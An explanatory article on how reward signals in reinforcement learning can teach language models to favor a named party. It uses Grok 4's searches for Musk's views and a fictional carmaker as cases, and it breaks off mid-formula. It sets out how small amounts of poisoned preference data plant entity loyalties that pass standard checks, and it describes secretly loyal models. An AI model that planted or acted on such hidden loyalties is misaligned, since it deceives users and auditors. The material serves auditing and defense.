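# Tracing a model's favoritism to the reward signal that taught it

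## What it means for a reward to teach a model to favor someone

A language model learns its behavior in stages. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of text (pretraining). They then usually train it to imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). After that, they have it write its own responses and reinforce the ones that score well (reinforcement learning). Any of these stages can give the model an entity preference, or favoritism, which is a tendency to treat one named person, company, state or group better than comparable ones. Favoritism that comes from reinforcement learning is hard to trace because the training data may contain no praise of the favored party.

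In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a new model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Its reasoning trace showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed the behavior with a question about colonizing Mars. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025), it also appeared with questions about abortion and immigration, but not with one about the best type of mango. When another user asked the Israel question, Grok 4 searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

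xAI gave its explanation on 15 July. Asked what it thinks, the company wrote, the model reasons that an AI has no opinions, but it knows that xAI built it, so it searches for what xAI or Musk has said "to align itself with the company". As an account of what happens inside one response this is quite informative. It leaves open why training produced a model that takes this route, since wanting to match the company's views is the very preference in need of explaining. xAI's remedy was a new line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before each conversation. The line required answers to come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. A few days earlier, as The Decoder reported, xAI had also promised "a fix to the underlying model".

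An outsider could not tell which of several sources led the model to favor Musk. Pretraining text links xAI to Musk and includes many people who defer to their bosses. SFT examples might have shown responses that checked the company's position first. The reward might have been higher for answers that agreed with Musk. Or the system prompt might have included an instruction to favor him.

Outsiders could inspect only the system prompt. Willison got Grok 4 to print it and found no mention of Musk. The cause had been easier to find in February 2025, when users read Grok's published prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction, Fortune (2025) reported. But a model's behavior can change even when its prompt does not. The Decoder described tests from April 2025 in which Grok had stopped repeating its earlier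 criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt was the same. Outsiders had almost no information about the other three sources because xAI had not published a system card, the document in which developers describe a model's training data and methods.

In November 2025, Grok similarly produced claims that Musk was fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Musk blamed adversarial prompting, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. The same month, xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) announced a model whose personality and alignment the company had tuned by reinforcement learning, with "frontier agentic reasoning models as reward models". This training method makes the reward a sensible place to look, but it isn't evidence that the reward was at fault, and nobody has publicly established the cause.

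### An example and a score

Suppose an SFT dataset pairs the question of which electric car to buy with a response that recommends Norvik, a fictitious carmaker. Training raises the probability of that response word by word, whatever the model would otherwise have written. Anyone who searches the dataset for "Norvik" will find the example.

Now suppose that the file holds only questions. The model writes the answers, a few of which happen to recommend Norvik, and a scoring program gives those few slightly higher marks, so training makes such answers more common. An investigator who searches the file for "Norvik" will find nothing. The training logs contain many mentions, but the model wrote them all, and most result from the preference that the investigator is trying to explain.

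The loop behind this is short. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard version for language models:

1. A prompt x comes from a dataset.
2. The policy generates one or more responses y to it. "Policy" means the model under training, seen as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses, and each response is a rollout.
3. A reward signal gives each rollout a score r(x, y).
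4. An update changes the model's weights so that high-scoring rollouts become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The loop then begins again with the changed policy.

Over the whole run the optimizer seeks the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model before reinforcement learning, KL measures how far the policy has moved from it, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The score usually applies to the whole response. An answer that explains charging times well and also recommends Norvik gets one score, so when the good explanation raises that score, training reinforces the mention of the brand too.

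Say the policy writes eight equally good answers to the car question, and two of them recommend Norvik. The two Norvik answers score 2.4 and the other six score 2.0, so the average is 2.1. Many algorithms subtract an average of this kind from each rollout's score to get its advantage, which here is +0.3 for each Norvik answer and −0.1 for each of the others. The update makes Norvik answers a little more likely, and over many updates a gap of 0.4 can turn recommending Norvik into a habit. If the base rate had been zero, meaning that the policy never recommended Norvik before the reward was introduced, there would have been no Norvik answers to reinforce.

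### Where the number comes from

Often the score comes from a reward model. This is a language model that developers have converted to output a single number, and they train it on preference labels: an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The usual bridge from labels to scores is the Bradley-Terry rule, which Lambert writes as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

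where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. In practice it minimizes −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), averaged over pairs of a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. Only differences between scores matter. Add a hundred to every score and the rule predicts the same choices.

The rule turns a tilt in the labels directly into a tilt in the reward. Suppose annotators compare matched pairs, answers that are alike except that one recommends Norvik and the other a rival, and that they choose Norvik 60 percent of the time. The best-fitting scores then differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, which is the reward gap in the example above. A 60–40 split hardly looks like partisanship. It looks like ordinary disagreement among annotators. (Real datasets contain few pairs this clean, so a reward model has to infer the effect of a name from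 answers that differ in many other ways, and the gap it arrives at may be larger or smaller than the annotators' own.)

A grader also produces scores, but it needs no preference labels. It is either a program that checks an answer or a language model prompted to mark one, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt about a museum exhibit. One criterion requires exactly five artifacts, which a few lines of code could verify, while another requires "a sense of intrigue and mystery", which depends a good deal on the grader's taste. Developers generally also have a language model write the rubric for each prompt, so a model's leanings can affect both the criteria and the marking.

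Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has a lot of noise and little bias, while data from AI judges has little noise and a lot of bias. Favoritism is a form of bias. Annotators' differing opinions of Norvik may partly cancel out, whereas a single grader that favors Norvik does so on every rollout. The closest documented case is self-preference, the tendency of language models to rate their own responses above those of other models, but it concerns who wrote a text rather than whom the text is about.

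An environment is a set of tasks together with the tools and the grader used to train on them. With tools, a rollout becomes a sequence of actions (a search, some reading, another search, an answer). The score typically arrives only at the end, and every step gets a share of the credit. Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts were steps like these. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that a model might train in environments where advancing the CEO's interests is a good proxy for the reward, and that something like this may have happened with Grok. This is conjecture, and xAI has released no training records that would let anyone test it.

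### Removing a rollout and removing a bias

Training-data attribution estimates how a model's behavior would differ if some piece of its training data had been absent. In SFT, this difference is simple to define, though not to compute. Let f measure the behavior, such as how often the model recommends Norvik. Let θ be the trained weights and θ₋z the weights after training without example z. Removing z changes f by f(θ₋z) − f(θ).

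This definition assumes that the other examples stay the same. Hu and Wu (2025) point out in *A Snapshot of Influence* that in reinforcement learning they don't, because each rollout changes the policy, which then generates the later rollouts. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) include this effect in the definition. They remove one use of one sample from one update, rerun the rest of training with the new rollouts that result, and compare the final policies.

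Apply that to Norvik. Delete one of the two Norvik answers from the batch of eight. The remaining scores average 2.06, and the surviving Norvik answer has an advantage of 0.34. This batch pushes somewhat less hard toward Norvik than it did before. The next batch contains new Norvik answers, the reward still gives them 0.4 extra, and after a thousand updates the policy will very likely have ended up in much the same place. So the deleted rollout had an effect near zero. The same goes for nearly every other rollout in the run, taken singly. (A very rare early one could be an exception. If the policy recommended Norvik once in ten thousand answers, losing that one might delay the whole process.)

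If we keep all the rollouts but correct the reward so that swapping one carmaker's name for another never changes a score, all eight answers get 2.0 and every advantage is zero. Nothing pushes the policy toward Norvik in this batch or any later one, so the preference never develops. An investigator who only deleted rollouts one at a time could conclude that nothing in particular caused the preference, even though a single defect in the reward caused all of it.

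Deleting all the Norvik answers at once comes closer to the effect of fixing the reward, and in this simple example it works just as well. But if the Norvik answers were also the clearest ones, deleting them would remove what they teach the policy about clarity as well as the preference for the brand. "Remove the bias" is also ambiguous, because lowering the scores of Norvik's answers to 2.0 or raising the rivals' to 2.4 would make the carmakers equal. If an answer that names no carmaker scores 2.2, the first change teaches the policy to avoid brand names and the second teaches it to use them.

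### Why the source matters

Much of the interest in favoritism comes from worry about deliberate tampering. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) describes a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The summary in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also requires that someone caused the loyalty on purpose. By that definition, a model that learned to favor Norvik from careless labels shows favoritism but not a secret loyalty, even if the people who buy the cars would notice no difference.

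Telling accidental loyalty from intentional loyalty requires finding its source. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives a badly designed reward function as its example of how a model might become loyal to a CEO by accident, and an employee tampering with post-training data as its example of intent. The essay argues that tampering enters the pipeline from outside and so tends to leave traces in logs, datasets and commit histories. For instance, Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) used SFT to install a loyalty to a politician, which requires training examples that somebody could in principle find.

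Even if a model learned a preference from its reward, someone may have put it there deliberately. The essay counts poisoning the human feedback among the possible attacks, and a person can bend a rubric on purpose. Investigators who trace a preference to the reward still need to find out who wrote the criteria, who instructed the annotators, and when the grader changed. The principal's identity is also a clue. The essay reasons that a loyalty is weaker evidence of a plot the more prominent the principal is in the training data, so a model's loyalty to its maker's famous owner is rather weak evidence.

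The right fix depends just as much on the source of the favoritism. A line in the system prompt helps only while it is there and the model follows it. If the reward caused the favoritism, deleting suspicious SFT examples will not help, and further training against the same reward can rebuild the preference.

Two policies trained against the same reward model may learn the same preference even if they have no training text in common, so a defect found in one is a reason to check the other. Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* discusses scenarios in which a loyal AI tampers with its successors' training to pass on its loyalty. If a developer keeps using a reward with an unnoticed bias, that bias could reach successor models without any tampering.

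### Six places to look

A preference that appears during reinforcement learning can come from any of six sources, and more than one may contribute. Most experiments on these sources concern planted tokens, sycophancy or verbal habits, such as OpenAI's models repeatedly mentioning goblins, rather than loyalty to a person.

- The preference labels. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that labels are judgments, which depend on instructions, cultural context and time pressure, and that a labeler may reward confidence in a wrong answer. A labeler who finds a familiar brand reassuring could reward it in much the same way.
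- The reward model's own base model. Developers build reward models out of pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models on different base models, controlled for the preference data, and found value biases that followed the base. These were broad values, so a fondness for one company inherited by the same route is a reasonable extrapolation and no more than that.
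- The rubric. It need not name anyone. A criterion that gives points for recommending "established manufacturers" would help Norvik if Norvik is old.
- The environment. A search tool that returns one company's pages first, or a set of tasks in which that company is usually the right answer, can make favoring it pay even under an impartial grader.
- The policy's earlier habits. Suppose the reward is indifferent to carmakers but favors short, decisive answers, and the policy already tends to name Norvik when it is being decisive. Reinforcing decisiveness then reinforces Norvik.
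- Reused outputs. Developers often train one model on text that another wrote. For DeepSeek-R1, as Lambert recounts, the developers sampled from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model, in this case from late in reinforcement learning), filtered the results, and built an SFT dataset of about 800,000 examples. Had a reward taught that checkpoint to favor someone, the favoritism could have passed into the dataset as ordinary-looking examples. A search for the favored name would then succeed, and would show where the next model learned the preference without showing where the preference began.

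## How a small bias in the reward becomes a strong preference

In the Norvik example, answers that recommended the carmaker scored 0.4 higher than answers that did not. The effect of this difference depends on how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting point.

### From a gap in reward to a change in odds

The training objective, E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), has an exact optimum, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

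π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short proof. Fix a prompt and look for the probabilities π(y) that maximize

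Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

while summing to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. So the derivative with respect to π(y), which is r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β, must have the same value for every response. Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant, and exponentiating both sides gives the formula.

Now suppose that every Norvik answer scores δ more than every other answer, and that the policy starts out recommending Norvik with probability p. Divide the new probability of a Norvik answer by the new probability of any other answer. Z(x) cancels, as does the reward that all the answers have in common, and what remains is

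new odds = p/(1 − p) · exp(δ/β)

With a base rate of 2 percent, the starting odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. If β = 0.1, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by exp(2), about 7.4, and the policy ends up recommending Norvik in 13 percent of its answers. A gap of 0.5 multiplies them by exp(5), about 148, and the policy recommends Norvik in 75 percent of its answers. The table adds two other gaps and two other base rates for the same β.

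| Reward gap δ | Odds multiplied by | From a base rate of 0.1% | From 2% | From 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 5.3% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 13% | 65% |
| 0.4 | 55 | 5.2% | 53% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 148 | 13% | 75% | 97% |

Only the ratio δ/β matters. A gap that is tiny compared with the full range of scores still has a large effect if it is several times larger than β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that setting, a gap of 0.01 raises Norvik from 2 percent to 99.8 percent.

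The same arithmetic applies to the annotators' 60–40 split in favor of Norvik. The reward gap is ln(1.5), so exp(δ/β) is 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the policy's odds of recommending Norvik rise by a factor of 1.5, which matches the annotators' odds of 3 to 2. With β = 0.1, they rise by a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that used to recommend Norvik in one answer out of fifty would then recommend it in more than half.

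GX-Chen and colleagues point out that when two answers earn equal rewards, their relative probabilities stay what they were under π_ref, however low β is. A policy that already named Norvik three times as often as a rival would still do so at the optimum under a perfectly fair reward, and real training can widen even that ratio.

The formula describes an ideal end point that real training may not reach. Some recipes have no such end point because they drop the KL penalty, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does for mathematical reasoning with tools. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes this case. Under idealized learning dynamics, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly, so a constant gap in Norvik's favor keeps multiplying its odds for as long as training lasts. On this account, the penalty only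 opposes a pressure that comes from maximizing expected reward.

### When the answers do not all share the same gap

Real Norvik answers would vary in quality, so they would not all score exactly δ more than the rest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the result for any class of responses, with sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) as its case. In the notation used here, training multiplies the odds of the class by the ratio of the average of exp(r/β) over responses in the class to the same average over responses outside it.

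That average differs from the average reward. Suppose that one Norvik answer in ten scores 0.5 above the rivals' answers and the other nine score 0.1 below them. The average Norvik answer then scores 0.04 below a rival's. But with β = 0.1, the few high-scoring answers dominate the exponential average, the odds of a Norvik answer rise about fifteenfold, and the share of Norvik answers goes from 2 percent to 24 percent. With β = 1, the same scores would make Norvik answers slightly rarer. So an average gap close to zero does not rule out the reward signal as the source of the favoritism, especially when the penalty is weak.

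Shapira and colleagues also tested whether a measured reward gap predicts behavior. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then sampled responses from an ordinary instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This result is more impressive because they had measured the gap on a different model's responses. The experiments did not involve companies or politicians. The same algebra applies to them because it does not depend on the class of responses, but the 30 to 40 percent figure should not be assumed to apply.

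### Dividing by the spread

The calculations so far use raw scores. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper, does not. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and, as Lambert describes, normalizes each one's score by the group's mean and standard deviation:

advantage of rollout i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

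In the batch of eight car answers, subtracting the mean alone gave the two Norvik answers an advantage of +0.3. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the eight scores, 0.173, which raises the advantage to +1.73. If the Norvik answers had scored only 0.004 more than the others, their excess over the mean would have been 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.00173, so the advantage would still have been +1.73.

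In a small example, three rollouts in a group of four score c, and the fourth scores c + b, where b is a tiny bonus for mentioning Norvik.

- The mean is c + b/4.
- The favored rollout is 3b/4 above the mean, and each of the others is b/4 below it.
- The variance is (9b²/16 + 3 · b²/16)/4 = 3b²/16, so the standard deviation is b√3/4.
- The favored rollout's advantage is (3b/4)/(b√3/4) = √3, or about 1.73.

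The size of the bonus cancels out, so in this group, a grader that gives Norvik an extra thousandth of a point shifts the policy toward Norvik exactly as much as one that gives it an extra ten points.

The figure depends on how the software computes the standard deviation and which scores it pools. Some implementations divide the sum of squared deviations by G − 1 instead of the group size G, which makes the advantage of a lone favored rollout (G − 1)/√G, or 1.5 for a group of four. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a study of agents that take many steps per attempt, describes an implementation that normalizes over every step of every attempt in a group. This pools up to 200 scores, so one sample's advantage can reach about 14.

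Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this hardly reduces the advantage from a small bonus. With a constant of 0.0001, a bonus of 0.01 still yields an advantage of 1.69, and a bonus of 0.001 yields 1.41. The advantage falls much only when the bonus is about as small as the constant, to 0.52 for a bonus of 0.0001. If the software instead sets a floor of 0.1 on the divisor, the bonus of 0.01 gives an advantage of 0.075, and halving the bonus halves the advantage. The policy still learns to favor Norvik, but at a pace that reflects the size of the bias. A gap of 0.4 would be unaffected, since its standard deviation is already above the floor.

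All this assumes that the rollouts otherwise tie. If the other parts of the score vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, a bonus of 0.01 adds only about 0.015 to the favored rollout's advantage. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* states more generally that a small component of the reward dominates the advantage when its own spread far exceeds both the remaining spread and the constant, and vanishes in the reverse case. A hidden bias toward a company should therefore have most of its effect on prompts where the policy's answers are about equally good, such as a question about which of several decent cars to buy.

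Something similar happens with film recommendations. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on Reddit threads in which several people had answered a request. They considered rewarding each suggested title by the share of responders who named it. If only one list in a group contains a title that anyone named, GRPO gives that list the same advantage whether one responder in 40 named the title or all 40 did. This reward made one model's training diverge after about 850 steps. Another model trained well on it with a control on list length, so Li and colleagues call the magnification a worst case.

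Several groups have stopped dividing by the standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that the division gives rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 similar advantages to rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and reports faster improvement and higher peak rewards without it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also found that removing it helped when scores were dense and noisy, but made little difference on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. Their concern was random error, but the division magnifies a grader's consistent bias toward one company in the same way. Without it, the bonus of 0.01 in a group of four would earn an advantage of 0.0075, which the KL penalty could counteract much more easily.

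### Keeping the best of N

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a reward model. The developer samples N responses to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, and either shows it to the user or trains the policy to imitate it.

If the policy mentions an entity with probability p, one sample fails to mention it with probability 1 − p, and N independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them mentions it is therefore

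1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 5.3 percent and N = 32, this is 1 − 0.947³², or about 82 percent. A reward model that always ranks responses containing the entity first will select one whenever it is available, which raises the entity's share from 5.3 percent to about 82 percent. If the entity doesn't affect the ranking, its share stays at 5.3 percent on average. Most biased reward models would fall somewhere in between. As in GRPO, the size of the bonus doesn't matter when the candidates otherwise tie, because best-of-N uses only their order.

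Repeating the procedure compounds the effect. Suppose the policy mentions Norvik once in a thousand answers, the reward model always gives the top score to a Norvik answer if the sample contains one, and training reproduces the selected answers perfectly. With N = 32, the first round raises the rate to 3 percent, the second to 64 percent, and the third to almost 100 percent.

### Coca-Cola, Shell and four others

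In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave an early direct demonstration of this effect with named entities. To make a language model mention a chosen entity favorably or unfavorably, they added a small number of altered comparisons to two public preference datasets, one from Reddit and one from Anthropic, amounting to 1 percent and 4.6 percent of the originals. They tested both directions on each dataset for Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell, a total of 24 combinations. After SFT, they trained an 11-billion-parameter model through three rounds of best-of-N training with N = 32.

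Eighteen of the 24 combinations succeeded, meaning that the wanted mentions kept rising and reached at least 10 percent after the third round. On the Anthropic data, favorable mentions of Coca-Cola rose from 7.9 percent after SFT to 55.5, 97.4 and 99.9 percent over the three rounds. When the aim was praise, all six entities reached at least 95 percent on the Anthropic data and four of the six did so on the Reddit data, even though many of the prompts had nothing to do with the entities. Hostility was harder to instill, and no unfavorable combination came close to 95 percent.

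The usual check on a reward model would have missed all this. On ordinary held-out pairs, the affected reward models agreed with annotators 71.8 percent of the time on the Anthropic data and 72.7 percent on the Reddit data. The clean ones scored 71.8 and 72.6. The difference appeared only when Baumgärtner and colleagues compared a response containing the entity with the response that annotators had originally preferred. On the Anthropic data a clean reward model chose the one with the entity 22 percent of the time and an affected one 88 percent. (On the Reddit data the clean model already chose it 65 percent of the time, so something besides the altered comparisons, perhaps the writing style, was earning reward there too.)

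The bias also extended beyond the name. When the authors replaced each entity with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola or BP for Shell, the affected models' rate of choosing it fell by 24 points on the Anthropic data and 14 on the Reddit data, but they still chose the substitutes 64 and 75 percent of the time. A reward deliberately biased toward one entity may therefore also lead a model to favor similar ones.

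With one exception, combinations succeeded only if the reward model ranked the entity-bearing response above the originally preferred one at least 82.8 percent of the time. (This figure is unrelated to the 82 percent calculated above.) Whenever the model mentioned the entity in the wanted light more than 5.3 percent of the time after SFT, the combination succeeded. Both thresholds come from 24 runs of one model, so another training setup would probably have different ones. Favoritism should still require both a reward that ranks the entity highly and a policy that mentions it often enough to be ranked.

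The experiment does not isolate the effect of the reward, however. The SFT data also contained altered responses, so the policy had already learned to mention the entity before any reward model scored it. To see what the reward contributed, the researchers used a clean reward model to re-rank the responses that the affected policies had generated. After SFT and after the first round, the clean model selected few responses that mentioned the entity, while the affected reward model selected many from the same candidates. The clean model selected many only once most of the candidates mentioned the entity. The researchers only simulated this selection and did not train a policy on the results. The simulation still suggests that the biased reward caused much of the favoritism in the early rounds, and that getting SFT data and reward data from separate sources offers some protection.

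### What later experiments add

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3 percent of the preference data and left the SFT data clean. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, and tested 22 language models on Tesla, Starbucks, Trump and immigration. The models were meant to mention the entity only when the prompt contained a particular phrase, which is a narrower behavior than general favoritism. Altering the preference data alone worked, but very unevenly. Averaged over the four topics, the increase in mentions ranged from 0.7 to 82 percentage points across models. Llama-3-8b gained 86 points for Trump and under 6 for Tesla. Fu and colleagues suggest that the differences within a model may depend on how often its clean version mentions each entity, which would be another effect of the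 base rate.

They also varied the share of altered data from 0.01 to 5 percent and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly in a straight line with it. For Tesla in Llama-3-8b, their fitted line implies that each extra percentage point of altered data multiplied the mention rate by about four. The exponential formula has the same multiplicative shape, but it concerns the reward gap and they varied the amount of data, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

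A model's learned ranking may not show up in what it writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO to train two models on data in which 10 percent of the pairs were altered. Before training, the models gave the altered response a higher probability than its alternative in 6.5 percent and 1.3 percent of those altered pairs. After training, both did so in about 99 percent, but the intended behavior remained limited in their outputs. One possible explanation in the paper is that DPO optimizes which of two responses is more likely, and both can still be unlikely. Finding that a model ranks pro-Norvik answers above the alternatives therefore does not by itself show that it recommends Norvik.

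*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that GRPO with rule-based rewards, such as checking a numerical answer, has no preference labels to alter, and calls it essentially robust to this kind of poisoning. That rules out one of the six sources of favoritism, but the rule itself, or a language model grading by a rubric, could still favor someone.

### What the policy never writes

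Under the exponential formula, a large enough reward gap overcomes any base rate above zero. A low base rate is a much bigger obstacle in real training, which works from samples.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured this with a deliberately silly target, the line from *Forrest Gump* about life and a box of chocolates. They rewarded a model only when its output contained the quotation, and used 10,000 samples to estimate how often each model produced it before and after reinforcement learning.

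| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |

These models differ in more than their base rates, but Clay and colleagues also changed the base rate within each model. After SFT had taught Qwen3-8B to produce the line 42.8 percent of the time, the same reward raised the rate to 100 percent. After SFT had suppressed the line in Qwen2-7B, the reward that had previously raised that model's rate to 99.9 percent left it at zero.

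The pattern follows from 1 − (1 − p)^N, the probability that the quotation appears at least once in a group of N rollouts when its base rate is p. With groups of eight, a base rate of 3.52 percent puts the quotation in one group out of four, and a base rate of 0.48 percent puts it in one out of 26. In all the other groups, every rollout earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about the quotation. Even Qwen2-7B's quotation rate stayed nearly flat for about 40 steps before it rose sharply, so an investigator who looks only at the start of a run could easily miss a preference that is about to appear.

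For named entities, this means that a biased reward mostly favors those the policy already mentions. A large carmaker appears in many answers about cars before any reward is applied. A start-up that the policy names once in a hundred thousand answers would appear in about one of every 12,500 groups of eight, so a reward for mentioning it would have almost nothing to reinforce. If a finished model constantly recommends that start-up, the investigator should suspect that something else first led the model to mention it, such as SFT examples or a search tool that returned the company's pages.

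A reward that gives partial credit can get around this limit. When Clay and colleagues scored Qwen3-1.7B by how closely its output resembled the quotation, its rate of exact matches rose to nearly 50 percent, compared with 10 percent under the all-or-nothing reward. Another model initially solved a competition mathematics problem 3.9 percent of the time. Rewarding only the correct answer raised that rate to 10 percent, while giving credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92 percent. A version of that model trained to avoid the right answer did not recover it even with partial credit, though it did relearn some of the steps.

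There is no obvious intermediate step between omitting an entity's name and mentioning it, but a rubric can create one by accident. Suppose the policy never mentions Norvik, a Scandinavian carmaker, and the grader gives some credit for recommending any Scandinavian carmaker. Training makes Scandinavian cars more common in the answers, and Norvik begins to appear among them. Any extra points for Norvik can then reinforce those mentions.

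## Measuring the favoritism and finding the training stage where it appeared

A few examples, such as Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts, suggest a preference but don't show how strong it is or when the model acquired it. To learn both, an investigator needs a test that scores the preference numerically and has to run it on every checkpoint the developer saved. If the preference was already at full strength before a reward was introduced, that reward cannot have caused it.

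### Writing the matched pairs

The test uses matched pairs of prompts. An investigator might describe a car's range, price and repair record, ask for a rating out of ten, and run the prompt once with Norvik as the maker and once with each of several rivals. The prompts should resemble the ones where users first noticed the preference, because it may be much more common in one product setting than in others.

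In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) swapped the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries in this way. They wrote each sentence so that the right answer didn't depend on which name was in it. One describes an entity whose funding claims collapsed when partners asked for verification, so the label should be "not credible" whether the entity is Sweden or Algeria. They then measured how many standard deviations each entity's score was from the average for all entities on the same sentence. Across 16 open-weight models, Google scored 0.82 standard deviations above the average company, and Donald Trump scored 0.87 below the average politician.

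Such gaps can reflect how well known a brand is. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) presented three commercial models with ten skincare products that had identical ratings, prices and descriptions, one under a real brand name and nine under invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. Comparing Norvik with unknown carmakers would show little more than that the model recognizes the name, so the rivals should be about as well known as Norvik and have a similar position in the market. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) found very limited evidence that six models favored brands for being popular. For cordless drills and hiking jackets, they leaned toward premium brands instead.

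Merit matters even more. In Chu and Hou's experiments, an invented brand won half the time once its rating was about 0.075 stars higher than the real brand's. If the prompt leaves out the specifications, the model may fill them in from what it knows, so a preference for Norvik could be a fair judgment of its cars. Stating equal specifications rules out that explanation.

When two subjects can't be matched, as with the records of two politicians or the scandals of two companies, other developers' models can serve as the control. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven AI companies about 206 negative news stories concerning those companies, and had judge models score how favorable each answer was. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a company's own models average 0.62 on its scandals and 0.50 on everyone else's, a difference of 0.12. Other companies' models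 average 0.55 and 0.50 on the same stories, so the company's scandals are evidently a little milder, which accounts for 0.05 of the difference. The remaining 0.07 is favoritism. Finke and Casper estimated this remainder while also adjusting for the prompt's wording and the judge. It was 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI, with no detectable favoritism for Alibaba, Meta or Google. The paper does not settle what caused the favoritism.

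Testing whether a model favors its own maker requires one more control, which is to change the identity the model is given. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) gave models false identities and found that their preferences between AI companies reversed to match. If a preference changes with the stated identity, the model has learned to favor whichever company is presented as its maker, and an investigator looking for a reward attached to one company's name may be looking for the wrong thing. *Value Leakage* (2026) showed models the same social media post with their own company tagged, with another company tagged, or with no tag. The untagged post provides a baseline for distinguishing favoring one company from disfavoring the others.

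Finally, models often prefer the first option or a particular letter. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) dealt with a similar problem by presenting every pair of tasks in four versions, with either task first and either task assigned to "heads". The same design works for cars. If a model chooses option A 58 percent of the time regardless of what it contains, the extra 8 points help Norvik in half the versions and hurt it in the other half.

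### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose each comparison ends in a choice between Norvik and an equally good rival, so an impartial model would choose Norvik half the time. The number of independent comparisons needed to detect a true rate of 55 percent is

n = [(1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.55 · 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]²

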